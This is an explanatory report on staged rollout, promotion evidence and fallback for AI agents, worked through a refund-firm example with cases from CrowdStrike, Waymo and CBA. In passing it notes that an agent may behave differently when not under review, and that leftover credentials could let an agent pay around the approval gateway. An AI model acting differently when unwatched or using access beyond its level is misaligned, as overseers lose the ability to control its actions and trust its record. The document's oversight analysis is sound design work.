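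Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, partly because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. The firm could separate the effects of the new model and the higher level by running four groups, one for each combination, but in one group a new model with no track record would be paying refunds without approval. It is safer to introduce the new model at Level 1 and promote it once it has a record of its own.

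When an agent's safety score falls below a set minimum, AWS's design lowers its tier and restores the last stable version at the same time. Changing both makes the cause harder to identify, but in an emergency, stopping the damage matters more.

### An update sent to everyone at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The failure disrupted hospitals and airlines. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

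CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, when the software supplied only 20 inputs. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value in the last field, because the software never had to read it. This was true of the rules CrowdStrike tested and the four it deployed in March and April. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

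CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own employees, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It didn't do this for these smaller updates, which it had designed for responding quickly to new threats. Earlier deployments had also given it confidence, although none of them had used the faulty field. CrowdStrike concluded in its root-cause report that every such update should go out in stages, starting with a canary and waiting after each wider group. If the first group had been 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

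Staging would have worked well here because the fault appeared quickly on the computers that received the update. Staging didn't help in Google's 2025 outage, where nothing triggered the faulty code during the rollout.

### What staging costs

The usual objection to staging is that it is slow and expensive. CrowdStrike had a serious reason to hurry, since a delay could leave customers exposed to a new kind of attack. The robot experiment by Qin and colleagues also partly supports the objection. Installing every upgrade at once raised task success from 65.5% to 72.9%, while their staged process reached only 67.4%, about a quarter of the gain, though the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. In the final round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% without staging and zero with it, but the researchers had deliberately made some upgrades faulty, and the unstaged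 system did not screen for them.

A week in shadow costs the refund firm $12,000 more than a week at Level 1, because staff spend 400 more hours on the queue, at an assumed $30 an hour. The firm could reduce the extra cost by moving three quarters of the requests to Level 1 after the first week. It would continue the shadow comparison on the other 1,000, which would take 100 extra staff hours a week.

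Spending longer on the move from Level 1 to Level 2 takes no extra staff time, but customers wait longer for their refunds. If the firm eventually wants Level 3, each extra week also postpones a saving of 127 hours, or about $3,800, so the two weeks at 5% cost about $7,600.

Suppose the average refund is $20 and the agent pays every Level 2 refund twice until the weekly bank reconciliation. The firm would lose $80,000 if the whole queue were at Level 2, but $4,000 if only 5% were. The 5% stage would therefore prevent a loss of $76,000, which justifies its $7,600 cost if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. If the fault duplicated only one refund in ten, the stage would prevent a loss of $7,600 and pay for itself only if the fault were certain. On these figures, the firm should keep the 5% stage but cut it to one week, which halves the cost and still allows one bank reconciliation.

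## How much evidence justifies a promotion

Before the refund firm moves a queue to a higher level of autonomy, it has to decide what error rate it can accept and how many cases it needs to see to believe the agent meets that rate. The number of cases is mostly a matter of arithmetic, provided that reviewers are careful when they mark each refund as right or wrong.

### Counting corrections

The usual measure is the correction rate:

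correction rate = (refunds changed + refunds rejected) ÷ refunds reviewed

Suppose 4,000 late-delivery requests arrive in a week at Level 1. The agent fails to finish 100 of them, and staff handle those by hand. Of the 3,900 refunds it proposes, reviewers approve 3,820 unchanged, change 50 and reject 30. The correction rate is 80 out of 3,900, or 2.1%. If the firm counted only the refunds it paid, it would leave out the 30 rejections and get a rate of 1.3%. Jarmak warns against leaving out rejected and unfinished cases, because those are the cases where the agent failed. The firm should therefore report the 100 unfinished requests beside the correction rate. If it counted them as failures too, the failure rate would be 180 out of 4,000, or 4.5%.

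An approval rate is poor evidence for promoting an agent. If reviewers corrected the amount on every refund and then approved it, the approval rate would be 100% even though the agent got every amount wrong.

Corrections also differ in importance, since rewording a customer message matters less than stopping a payment to the wrong person. Jarmak advises teams to settle their categories before they look at the rates, which makes it harder to reclassify an awkward error afterwards. The refund firm might accept ordinary errors, such as a refund a few dollars off, in up to 3% of cases, but serious errors, such as paying the wrong customer, in no more than 0.1%.

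### What a clean record shows

Suppose reviewers have not yet found a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A small clean record is weak evidence. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, 20 clean trials give a limit of 13.9%, and 50 give 5.8%. A clean run of 250 cases, the size of one phase of Utah's AI prescription-renewal programme, would give 1.2%.

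The firm can also start from the limit it wants and work out how many clean cases it needs.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean cases needed | Late deliveries | Damaged goods | Billing disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 2.5 hours | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 13 hours | 1.4 days | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 days | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7.5 weeks | 20 weeks | 60 weeks |

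*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) puts the upper limit on an agent's failure rate after ten clean approvals at 25.9%. The chance that the next action fails is lower, at 1 in 12 (about 8%), if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start. After so short a record, a firm still can't rule out that its agent gets one case in four wrong.

A low limit also doesn't rule out errors. With 3,800 late-delivery refunds going out unchecked each week at Level 3, a rate of 0.1% means nearly four serious errors weekly.

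The weakest assumption is that requests are independent. When a delivery van breaks down, for example, dozens of customers may send almost identical complaints. If requests came in groups of ten that the agent got either all right or all wrong, 3,000 clean requests would provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the limit would be 1% instead of 0.1%. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about robot trials that share equipment and operators. The late-delivery queue can supply 3,000 cases in five days, but they all come from the same week's weather and customers, so the firm has good reason to wait longer than the table suggests.

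#### Records that include errors

The refund agent makes ordinary errors in about 2% of cases, so the firm can't wait for a long error-free record. An agent with that error rate has about 1 chance in 400 of getting 299 refunds right in a row. For a record that includes errors, the firm can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the highest error rate that would still produce that few errors or fewer at least 5% of the time. With 80 errors in 4,000 refunds, the upper limit is about 2.4%. With 10 errors in 500 refunds, the observed rate is also 2%, but the upper limit is about 3.4%.

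The number of cases needed rises steeply as the error limit approaches the agent's actual error rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes this pattern for software agents trained by trial and error. If reviewers keep finding errors in 2% of refunds, the firm needs about 150 cases to show that the rate is below 5%, 850 to show that it is below 3%, and 2,750 to show that it is below 2.5%. For billing disputes, collecting that many cases takes two days, twelve days and five and a half weeks, respectively.

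### Thresholds in published schemes

Several published schemes require much less evidence than this. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four tiers of trust for agents that help test and release software. An agent moves from making recommendations to acting with approval after 85% accuracy over 30 decisions. It gains limited autonomy after 90% agreement with human approvals over 50 actions, and wider autonomy after 95% success over 100 deployments with no policy violations. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate behind each record.

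| Record that just passes | Compatible true success rates |
| --- | --- |
| 26 of 30 | 69% to 96% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

An agent that just meets the last threshold could therefore be failing 11% of the time. In the late-delivery queue, that would mean 440 wrong refunds a week. The 100 cases needed to qualify would arrive there in about four hours. The condition of no policy violations is stricter, but an agent with none in 100 cases could still have a violation rate of up to 3%.

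Baqar and colleagues report a case study, but it can't validate the thresholds. The rollout lasted eight weeks and ended one tier below the top, so it never tested the 95% rule. They describe the results as "anonymized/simulated", and they give two different sets of figures for the drop in the share of releases that caused a failure (8.5% to 5.9% in the table, 9.8% to 6.1% in the text).

Another practitioner's rule, which Jarmak examined, is to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak found no measurement behind that figure. Taneja and Weber derive their thresholds from the failure rate an organisation will tolerate, which at least makes the choice explicit. They propose requiring 29 clean approvals in a row for writing documentation, where they suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate, and 149 for changes to business logic, where they suggest 2%.

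#### Improvement as a condition

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja look at the trend as well as the level. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive blocks, or windows, and promote the skill when it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The latest rate is at or below a set limit.
- If there is a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs reach its quality threshold.
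- A person authorises the promotion.

An agent can meet the first condition by luck. If the refund agent has a steady error rate of 2% and each window contains 100 refunds, the latest window will look better than the one three windows earlier about 40% of the time. The condition can also hold back an excellent agent that has little room to improve. Weber and Taneja don't specify a window size or a limit, and their pilot tested the quality of written advice, not the promotion rule.

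#### Slow promotion, fast demotion

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, counts working cycles instead of cases. An agent needs at least three successful cycles for the first promotion, five for the second and eight for the third. During those cycles, its error rate must stay below a threshold, it must make no critical errors, and the team must have enough people to carry out the checks at the new tier. Demotion is much faster. One critical error, two consecutive cycles above the error threshold or a shortage of reviewers is enough, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Bara makes demotion easier than promotion to counteract the pressure to delegate too early.

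The number of clean cycles is a poor measure of evidence because the number of cases per cycle varies widely. In Bara's example, an agent writes three pieces of interface code in a two-week cycle. At that pace, five clean cycles would yield 15 cases, and the agent's error rate could still be as high as 18%. The refund firm would handle 40,000 late-delivery requests in the same ten weeks. Bara describes the thresholds as estimates that still need calibration and reports no field evaluation, so neither scheme's promotion rule is supported by evidence from live use.

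### Checking until the agent passes

The limits above also assume that the firm decides in advance how many cases to collect, but a manager may check the results every morning and promote the queue on the first day they look good.

Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, which the firm considers unacceptable, and the rule requires a clean batch of 59. The agent has a 4.8% chance of passing on any one batch. If the firm tests a new batch each day and promotes the agent after the first clean one, the agent has a 39% chance of passing within ten days and a 63% chance within twenty, even though its error rate stays at 5%.

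A rule that restarts the count after every error has the same problem. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs an average of 392 human approvals to reach 59 clean ones in a row. They use this figure to show how much reviewing is needed, but it is also the average number of requests before an unacceptable agent passes the test. The late-delivery queue handles 392 requests in less than 17 hours.

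Testing several versions at once also makes it more likely that a bad agent will pass by luck. If the firm tried eight prompts that each had a 5% error rate, there would be a 33% chance that at least one would produce a batch of 59 with no errors. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses a stricter statistical test when comparing many candidate procedures, to limit the expected share of false passes among those accepted. Live use must then show that each candidate is not worse than the existing procedure by more than a margin set in advance, and a person makes the final decision.

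The simplest remedy is to set the number of cases and the decision date in advance. If the agent fails, it stays at its current level, and only a changed version can start a new trial.

A firm that wants to check the results continuously needs a method that stays valid whenever testing stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, an upper limit that testers can recalculate after every case, to estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a failure not yet seen in testing. This would be useful to the refund firm, whose reviewers may know all about the agent's trouble with multi-parcel orders but not what else might go wrong. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the test cases are independent and come from an unchanging source, so the results of an October trial may not hold in December.

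### A sequential test

The firm can use a simpler method if it can name one error rate it would be happy with and another it would not accept. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method in the 1940s. After each case, the tester compares how likely the results so far would be at the two rates, and stops testing once the evidence for one rate over the other is strong enough.

Suppose the firm would be happy with 1% errors and would not accept 5%. It allows a 5% risk of promoting an agent with the higher rate and a 5% risk of holding back one with the lower rate. The test then works as follows:

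1. The score starts at 0.
2. Each correct refund adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.0412.
3. Each wrong refund adds ln(0.05/0.01), or +1.609.
4. The agent passes if the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944, and fails if it rises to +2.944.

An agent that makes no errors passes after 72 refunds, because 2.944 ÷ 0.0412 is 71.4. Each error cancels out about 39 correct refunds (1.609 ÷ 0.0412), so an agent needs 111 correct refunds to pass with one error and 150 with two. An agent fails if it makes two errors in the first eight refunds or three in the first 48.

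An agent that makes no errors needs 13 more cases here than under the 59-case rule, but the firm can check the results after every refund, and a good agent doesn't have to start again after one mistake. Deciding on an agent with a true error rate of 1% takes about 110 refunds on average.

The test's guarantees don't cover error rates between the two that the firm chose. The refund agent's 2% error rate falls between them, and an agent with that rate would pass about three times in four. If the firm isn't willing to accept 2%, it has to lower the unacceptable rate, and the trial will take longer. For serious errors, it might choose an acceptable rate of 0.1% and an unacceptable rate of 0.5%. An agent that made no errors would then need 734 cases to pass, and each error would add about 401 more.

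The arithmetic also partly supports Bara's rule of promoting slowly and demoting quickly, since one error here outweighs dozens of successes. But it doesn't support demoting the agent on the late-delivery queue after any single error, because the firm promoted it knowing that a 2% error rate would produce 80 ordinary errors a week.

### When reviewers stop looking

All of these calculations treat a reviewer's decision as the truth. If reviewers miss some errors and never reject a correct refund, then:

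correction rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose the agent's error rate is 2%. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors produce a correction rate of 1.8%. If they get bored and catch only 30%, the rate falls to 0.6%. The agent would seem three times as reliable as before, and it could meet both of the correction-rate conditions in *The Digital Apprentice*. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are.

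Missed errors weaken the evidence from a clean record in the same way. If reviewers catch 30% of serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate after 3,000 approvals without a problem is about 0.33%, not 0.1%. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the limit is about 0.7%.

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often, so new and experienced reviewers could also correct the same agent at quite different rates. The kind of decision matters too. According to Hyrax, a website that reported on Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but approve nearly all of its requests for single actions. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the smaller prompts. That is plausible, but users may also reject a sound plan because they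 have changed their minds about what they want.

#### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct way to check the reviewers is to plant errors. The firm could add 50 wrong refunds to a week's queue and count how many the reviewers catch, while the payment system blocks any they approve. If they catch 40, or 80%, and correct 1.6% of real refunds, the agent's error rate is about 2%. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 66% to 90%, which puts the agent's error rate between 1.8% and 2.4%. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Bara also recommends planting errors but expects it to be among the first practices that teams drop under pressure.

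A second reader can help estimate how many errors the agent really made. Suppose two people independently review the same 1,000 refunds. The first finds 15 errors, the second finds 12, and 9 are on both lists. The first reader caught 9 of the second's 12, or 75%, which suggests that the 15 errors are 75% of a total of 20. The agent's error rate is therefore about 2%, not the 1.5% found by the first reader alone. The second review takes 33 extra staff hours. The estimate will still be too low if some errors are so well hidden that both readers tend to miss them.

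Time per decision takes almost no effort to record. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja track how long each reviewer takes and how often they reject something or open the supporting evidence. The system stops accepting new procedures for a kind of work if approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence, and nobody rejects anything for a full quarter. Jarmak cautions that speed doesn't prove negligence, because a quick reviewer may be an expert. The refund firm could plant more errors in the queues of reviewers with short review times.

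The firm can also make careful review more likely. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, in which prompts that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance where explanations had not. Participants liked the most effective versions least. A refund reviewer might have to enter an amount before seeing the agent's proposal, though doing this for every request would use up much of the time that Level 1 saves. Jarmak also cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking was easier. The firm could easily apply that finding by putting the delivery date and the refund rule next to the proposed amount.

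Even perfect reviewers measure only how the agent behaves under review, which may differ from how it behaves without it.

### Earned or fixed autonomy

Designers disagree about whether a good enough record should qualify an agent for any level of autonomy. In *Soei*, a coding agent can earn every level up to unattended delivery, one class of task at a time, and it automatically loses a level if its results get worse. The argument for this is that a fixed limit on autonomy wastes staff time once the evidence shows that reviews find nothing.

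Others base at least some limits on an action's consequences, regardless of the agent's record. Taneja and Weber sort an agent's actions into 33 classes, and 13 of them, including access to credentials and destructive commands, can never run without approval. They argue that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. In Bara's framework, a person always reviews high-consequence work before delivery, even if the agent has a long record of success. Jarmak also permanently requires human approval for irreversible actions.

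Which approach works depends on the cost of an error. At $30 an hour, skipping a two-minute review saves $1. If an error that a reviewer would have stopped costs $1,000, skipping the review pays only if such errors happen less than once in 1,000 cases. The firm needs about 3,000 clean cases to show that, and it can collect them from the late-delivery queue in five days, so a record can settle the question for that queue.

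Suppose that a mistake in a billing dispute could expose another customer's bank details and cost the firm $100,000. The break-even rate is 1 in 100,000, and the firm would need about 300,000 clean cases, which would take more than eleven years at 500 a week. The firm would change the agent many times before then. For rare and severe failures, the firm's own record can't justify the promotion, so the firm has to decide based on how much harm a failure could do.

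One objection to this conclusion is that firms could get enough cases by pooling their records or by running the agent on hundreds of thousands of simulated disputes. But those cases would have to resemble each firm's own, which is hardest to establish for unusual failures.

A stronger objection is that human approval may not prevent severe failures either. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of them, each review would prevent much less damage, and about 41,000 clean cases would be enough to justify dropping it. Collecting that many would still take more than a year and a half. But a firm with such reviewers would let most severe failures through at Level 1, so a fixed rule requiring approval would give it little protection. It would do better with a control that works, such as an automated check or a hard limit on what the agent can do.

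Shajari combines the two approaches. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on its authority, and below that ceiling the agent's authority rises and falls with current evidence. The refund firm could set the ceiling at Level 3 for late deliveries and at Level 1 for billing disputes. It could raise the billing ceiling later by limiting the harm an error can do. If the agent had no access to other customers' bank details, the $100,000 mistake would be impossible, and the agent's record on billing disputes could then justify a higher level.

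## Falling back to the earlier level

Suppose the refund firm has fixed the agent's trouble with multi-parcel orders and moved refunds for late deliveries to Level 3. The agent pays 4,000 of these refunds a week and gets 1% of them wrong, and staff check a 5% sample. Then a delivery company changes its tracking codes, the agent starts misreading them, and the error rate rises to 5%. The firm wants people to approve these refunds again until it finds the cause.

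This is a fallback, which is easy to confuse with three other ways of intervening.

| Measure | What changes | What happens to late-delivery refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation | One case goes to a person | The agent pays all the others as before |
| Fallback | The segment's autonomy level | The agent proposes refunds and people approve them |
| Rollback | The version of the software, prompt or model | An older version pays refunds, still without approval |
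| Kill switch | The agent stops | Staff handle requests by hand, or customers wait |

The firm should return the queue from Level 3 straight to Level 1 rather than to Level 2, its previous level. Level 1 takes no more reviewer time than Level 2 and catches wrong refunds before payment.

Rollback wouldn't help here, because the delivery company changed its codes and the firm has no change of its own to undo. When an update causes the problem, AWS advises restoring a version the team has marked as known to be good. The previous version may not be one, since it may have gone live only an hour earlier. Rollback can also fail. When Qin and colleagues made a simulated robot's upgraded skill go wrong after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

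The firm can fall back before it knows what caused the fault. The agent still makes proposals, so each request takes staff 2 minutes instead of 8. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would see 200 wrong proposals a week. If they caught 90%, 20 wrong refunds a week would still go out, half as many as before the fault.

### The reversal, step by step

Suppose the tracking codes change on Monday at 9 a.m. By Thursday at 9 a.m., reviewers have found four errors in the sample instead of the usual one, and an alert goes to the queue's supervisor.

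The supervisor needs the authority to return the agent to the earlier level. Neither the system that Weber and Taneja propose in *Making Agents More Consistent* nor Bara's framework requires anyone to authorise a move towards less autonomy. These rules assume that the lower level is safer. That is usually true for refunds, because a customer can wait a day for $20, but it may not be true for a driverless car that stops in an intersection to wait for a person's answer.

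The supervisor then removes the gateway rule that allows payments without approval, which takes less than a minute. A test payment without approval should now fail. The firm should record the exact time of the change, because it will later need to know which refunds went out before it.

Some tasks will be half finished when the agent falls back to the earlier level. The agent may have paid a refund but not yet told the customer, who might then complain again and receive a second refund from staff. If the payment has gone out, the agent should finish the remaining harmless steps, such as updating the order record. If it hasn't, the request should go to a reviewer. This works only if the agent logs each step right after completing it.

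The payment system may also hold refunds that the agent has already sent. If it passes card refunds to the bank once a day at 6 p.m., at 9 a.m. on Thursday it holds about 357, of which about 18 are wrong. The new gateway rule doesn't affect these because they have already passed through the gateway. If the firm delays the batch, staff can check it in 12 hours and stop most of the wrong payments.

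Next, the firm should cancel the agent's old credentials, the keys or tokens that give it access to other systems, and issue new ones that allow only proposals. A token that the agent obtained on Wednesday may still work on Thursday, and if it gives direct access to the payment system, the agent can pay without going through the gateway. The firm also has to check for other copies of the agent and for scheduled jobs that use their own keys.

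### Repairing what the agent has already done

The firm can fully restore its own settings, including the autonomy level, the gateway rule and the agent's prompt. But Lonkar notes that rollback can't undo irreversible actions outside the system.

The firm can compensate for some actions. It can top up a refund that was too small, pay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, and ask for an overpayment back or write it off. Other actions have no remedy. If the agent emailed one customer's address to another, the firm can apologise, but the recipient has still seen it. If a bank's deadline for contesting a charge passed while the agent had the case, the firm can no longer object.

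Compensation also takes staff time. In three days the agent paid about 1,714 refunds, of which about 86 were wrong. Checking them all would take 57 hours and cost about $1,700. The errors would also total about $1,700 at most, if each refund was wrong by the full $20, so the firm would break even only if it recovered every dollar. Once the firm knows the cause, it can check fewer refunds. If the delivery company with the new codes carried a quarter of the parcels, staff could check those 430 refunds in 14 hours and find most of the errors. The firm should do at least this much, because it underpaid some customers and owes them the difference.

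It is better to sort the agent's actions this way before promotion, when the firm can still change how they work. For example, a delay can make a payment reversible. If every refund waited a day before leaving the payment system, the firm could cancel the last day's errors. A three-day wait would cover the whole period here. But customers would then wait longer than at Level 1, so a delay makes more sense for a few large refunds than for the whole queue.

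### What "instant" leaves out

A firm may describe its fallback as instant because the switch takes a minute. The loss depends on the whole time from the start of the fault to the switch:

extra wrong refunds = weekly refunds × rise in error rate × weeks until the switch

A rise from 1% to 5% on 4,000 refunds means 160 extra wrong refunds a week.

| Time from fault to switch | Extra wrong refunds |
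| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 day | 23 |
| 3 days | 69 |
| 1 week | 160 |

AWS sets a target of under five minutes for restoring an earlier version of an agent. Fast restoration is useful, but if the firm takes three days to notice the fault, cutting the restoration time from five minutes to one prevents less than a tenth of a refund on average.

Three days is a realistic delay at Level 3. Reviewers sample about 29 late-delivery refunds a day, or 86 in three days. In that sample, they would expect about one error at the old error rate and about four at the new rate. If the firm acts when it finds four or more errors in three days, it has a 63% chance of catching the fault in that period. When nothing is wrong, the chance of a false alarm is 1% per three-day period, which amounts to one or two false alarms a year. Acting on two errors would be faster but would raise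 the chance of a false alarm to about 21% per period.

The firm could shorten the delay by raising the sample from 5% to 20%. Reviewers would then see 86 refunds in 18 hours, and the fault would produce 17 extra wrong refunds instead of 69. The larger sample takes 20 more staff hours a week, or $600, and saves about $1,000 each time such a fault occurs. It would pay for itself only if faults occurred more than once every two weeks, which is unlikely. If each error cost $1,000 instead of $20, one fault every year and a half would justify it.

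### Automatic triggers

A hard trigger lowers the agent's autonomy level automatically, while a soft trigger alerts a person, who decides whether to lower it. Hard triggers suit serious events that software can recognise reliably, such as two refunds for the same order, or more than $3,000 in refunds in an hour when the average is about $480.

The correction rate is better suited to a soft trigger, at least in this queue. An unnecessary three-day fallback takes 54 extra reviewer hours, or about $1,600, while three more days of the tracking fault cost about $1,400 in wrong refunds. Since neither mistake is much worse than the other, it is worth having someone check the four errors for an hour, even though that delay allows about one more wrong refund. If all four involve the same delivery company, they probably did not happen by chance. The level should still drop automatically if nobody responds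 within about four hours, so that an alert on a Saturday night does not wait until Monday.

Weber and Taneja's system moves repeated tasks from an agent's step-by-step reasoning to fixed scripts. It returns a task to reasoning if a safety check fires, the script's results keep diverging from those of the reasoning path, the checks start firing at a different rate, or a person withdraws permission. A single divergence doesn't trigger the return, which protects against false alarms.

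#### One segment or all of them

The tracking fault affects only late deliveries, so that queue can fall back alone. But triggers that count errors in each queue separately can miss a fault in something all the queues share. Suppose a queue falls back after two serious errors in a day, and a fault in the payment tool causes one in each of the three queues that day. No queue reaches its limit, although three serious errors in a day are a clear sign of trouble. The firm therefore also needs a global trigger that counts errors across all queues.

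A global trigger should also fire when two queues fall back on the same day. If each of the three queues had a false alarm on 1% of days, two false alarms would coincide by chance only about once in nine years, so a shared cause is much more likely.

#### A gap between the thresholds

If the firm used the same threshold for promotion and demotion, a borderline agent would keep changing levels. Suppose the threshold and the agent's true error rate are both 3%. In any three-day period, the measured rate has a roughly even chance of being above or below the threshold, so the queue would change level about every six days. Each change would disrupt the reviewers' schedules, and nobody would know from week to week how many reviewers to assign to the queue.

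The remedy is to leave a gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. The firm could demote the queue after four errors in 86 refunds, or about 5%, and promote it again only when the correction rate at Level 1 is below 2%. An agent with a 3% error rate would still fall back, on average within two weeks, but it would then stay at Level 1. Reviewers check about 1,714 refunds every three days at that level, so a 3% agent has less than a 1% chance of showing a correction rate below 2%. The drawback is that the agent may spend those two weeks at Level 3 when the firm would rather have it at Level 1.

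### Enough people to take the work back

The switch is useful only if reviewers are available. The table shows what the firm would need if all the queues were at Level 3 with a 5% sample and each reviewer had 30 hours a week for this work.

| Fallback | Extra hours a week | Extra people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late deliveries to Level 1 | 127 | 4.2 |
| Late deliveries to handling by hand | 527 | 17.6 |
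| All three queues to Level 1 | 190 | 6.3 |
| All three queues to handling by hand | 790 | 26.3 |

Suppose the firm can find only two extra people. Including the 7 hours it already spends on the sample, it then has 67 hours a week, enough to approve 2,000 refunds. The other 2,000 join a backlog, and those customers start writing to ask where their money is.

A backlog like this can outlast the shortage that caused it. Brooker (2021) describes how a brief spike can leave a computer system permanently overloaded, because it spends all its time answering requests that the senders have given up on. Something similar can happen with refunds. Suppose the firm finds the missing staff after a week and has the full 133 hours again, but half of the 2,000 waiting customers send a message that takes 4 minutes to answer. Answering them takes 67 hours, so staff approve only 2,000 of the week's 4,000 new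 requests, and the backlog grows to 4,000. If half of those customers send a message the following week, answering them takes all 133 hours. Some customers will also have asked their bank to reverse the charge, so approving their refund pays them twice.

The firm can avoid this by returning only as many requests to human review as reviewers can handle. Two extra people can approve about 1,800 requests a week, which would cover the 1,000 that involve the faulty tracking codes, plus the largest of the rest. To do this, the firm needs to decide in advance which requests go to reviewers first and write that down as a rule. It could also pause the riskiest requests and tell those customers when to expect an answer.

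#### Waymo's backlog

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. The car is escalating a single case rather than falling back to an earlier level of autonomy, but both depend on people being free to respond.

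Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon but caused the cars little trouble at first. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

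Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had been effective in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The fleet then grew. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

A ratio like that depends on cars needing help at different times. If each of 3,000 cars needed one minute of help an hour, 50 assistants could provide it. But if 829 cars in one city each needed a minute of help every five minutes, it would take 166. These rates are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff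 intervene.

Waiting cars can also block each other. According to a post at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the remote-help system treats every car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Both are sensible, but the second gives the cars more autonomy in the conditions where they used to ask for it. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is some evidence that they can manage, but Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

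The refund firm could have the same problem if a delivery company went on strike. In a normal week, the agent fails to finish 100 late-delivery requests, which take staff 13 hours. A strike might double the queue to 8,000 requests and leave the agent unable to finish half of them. Staff would then need 533 hours, even if the firm didn't return the agent to its earlier level.

#### Cutting the staff too soon

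The people who could take the work back may also have left. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank had attributed a drop of about 2,000 calls a week to the bot. The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, overtime, and team leaders answering phones.

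The bank reversed the decision in August. It told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

It is hard to judge how well the voice bot worked, because the union is a party to the dispute and the sources include no full record of call volumes. But even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems small for 45 jobs. If 45 people each worked 30 hours a week, the calls would have to average about 40 minutes to fill their time.

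The bank changed its mind within weeks, while it could still offer the 45 people their existing jobs. A refund firm that discovers its mistake six months after its reviewers have left would have to hire and train new ones while the agent kept making errors or customers waited. A firm should keep its reviewers for a while after promoting the agent and give them other work. This delays the savings, but the firm can still return the queue to Level 1.

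### Staff who are out of practice

People who stay may get worse at work they no longer do. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The centres used it only on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months after.

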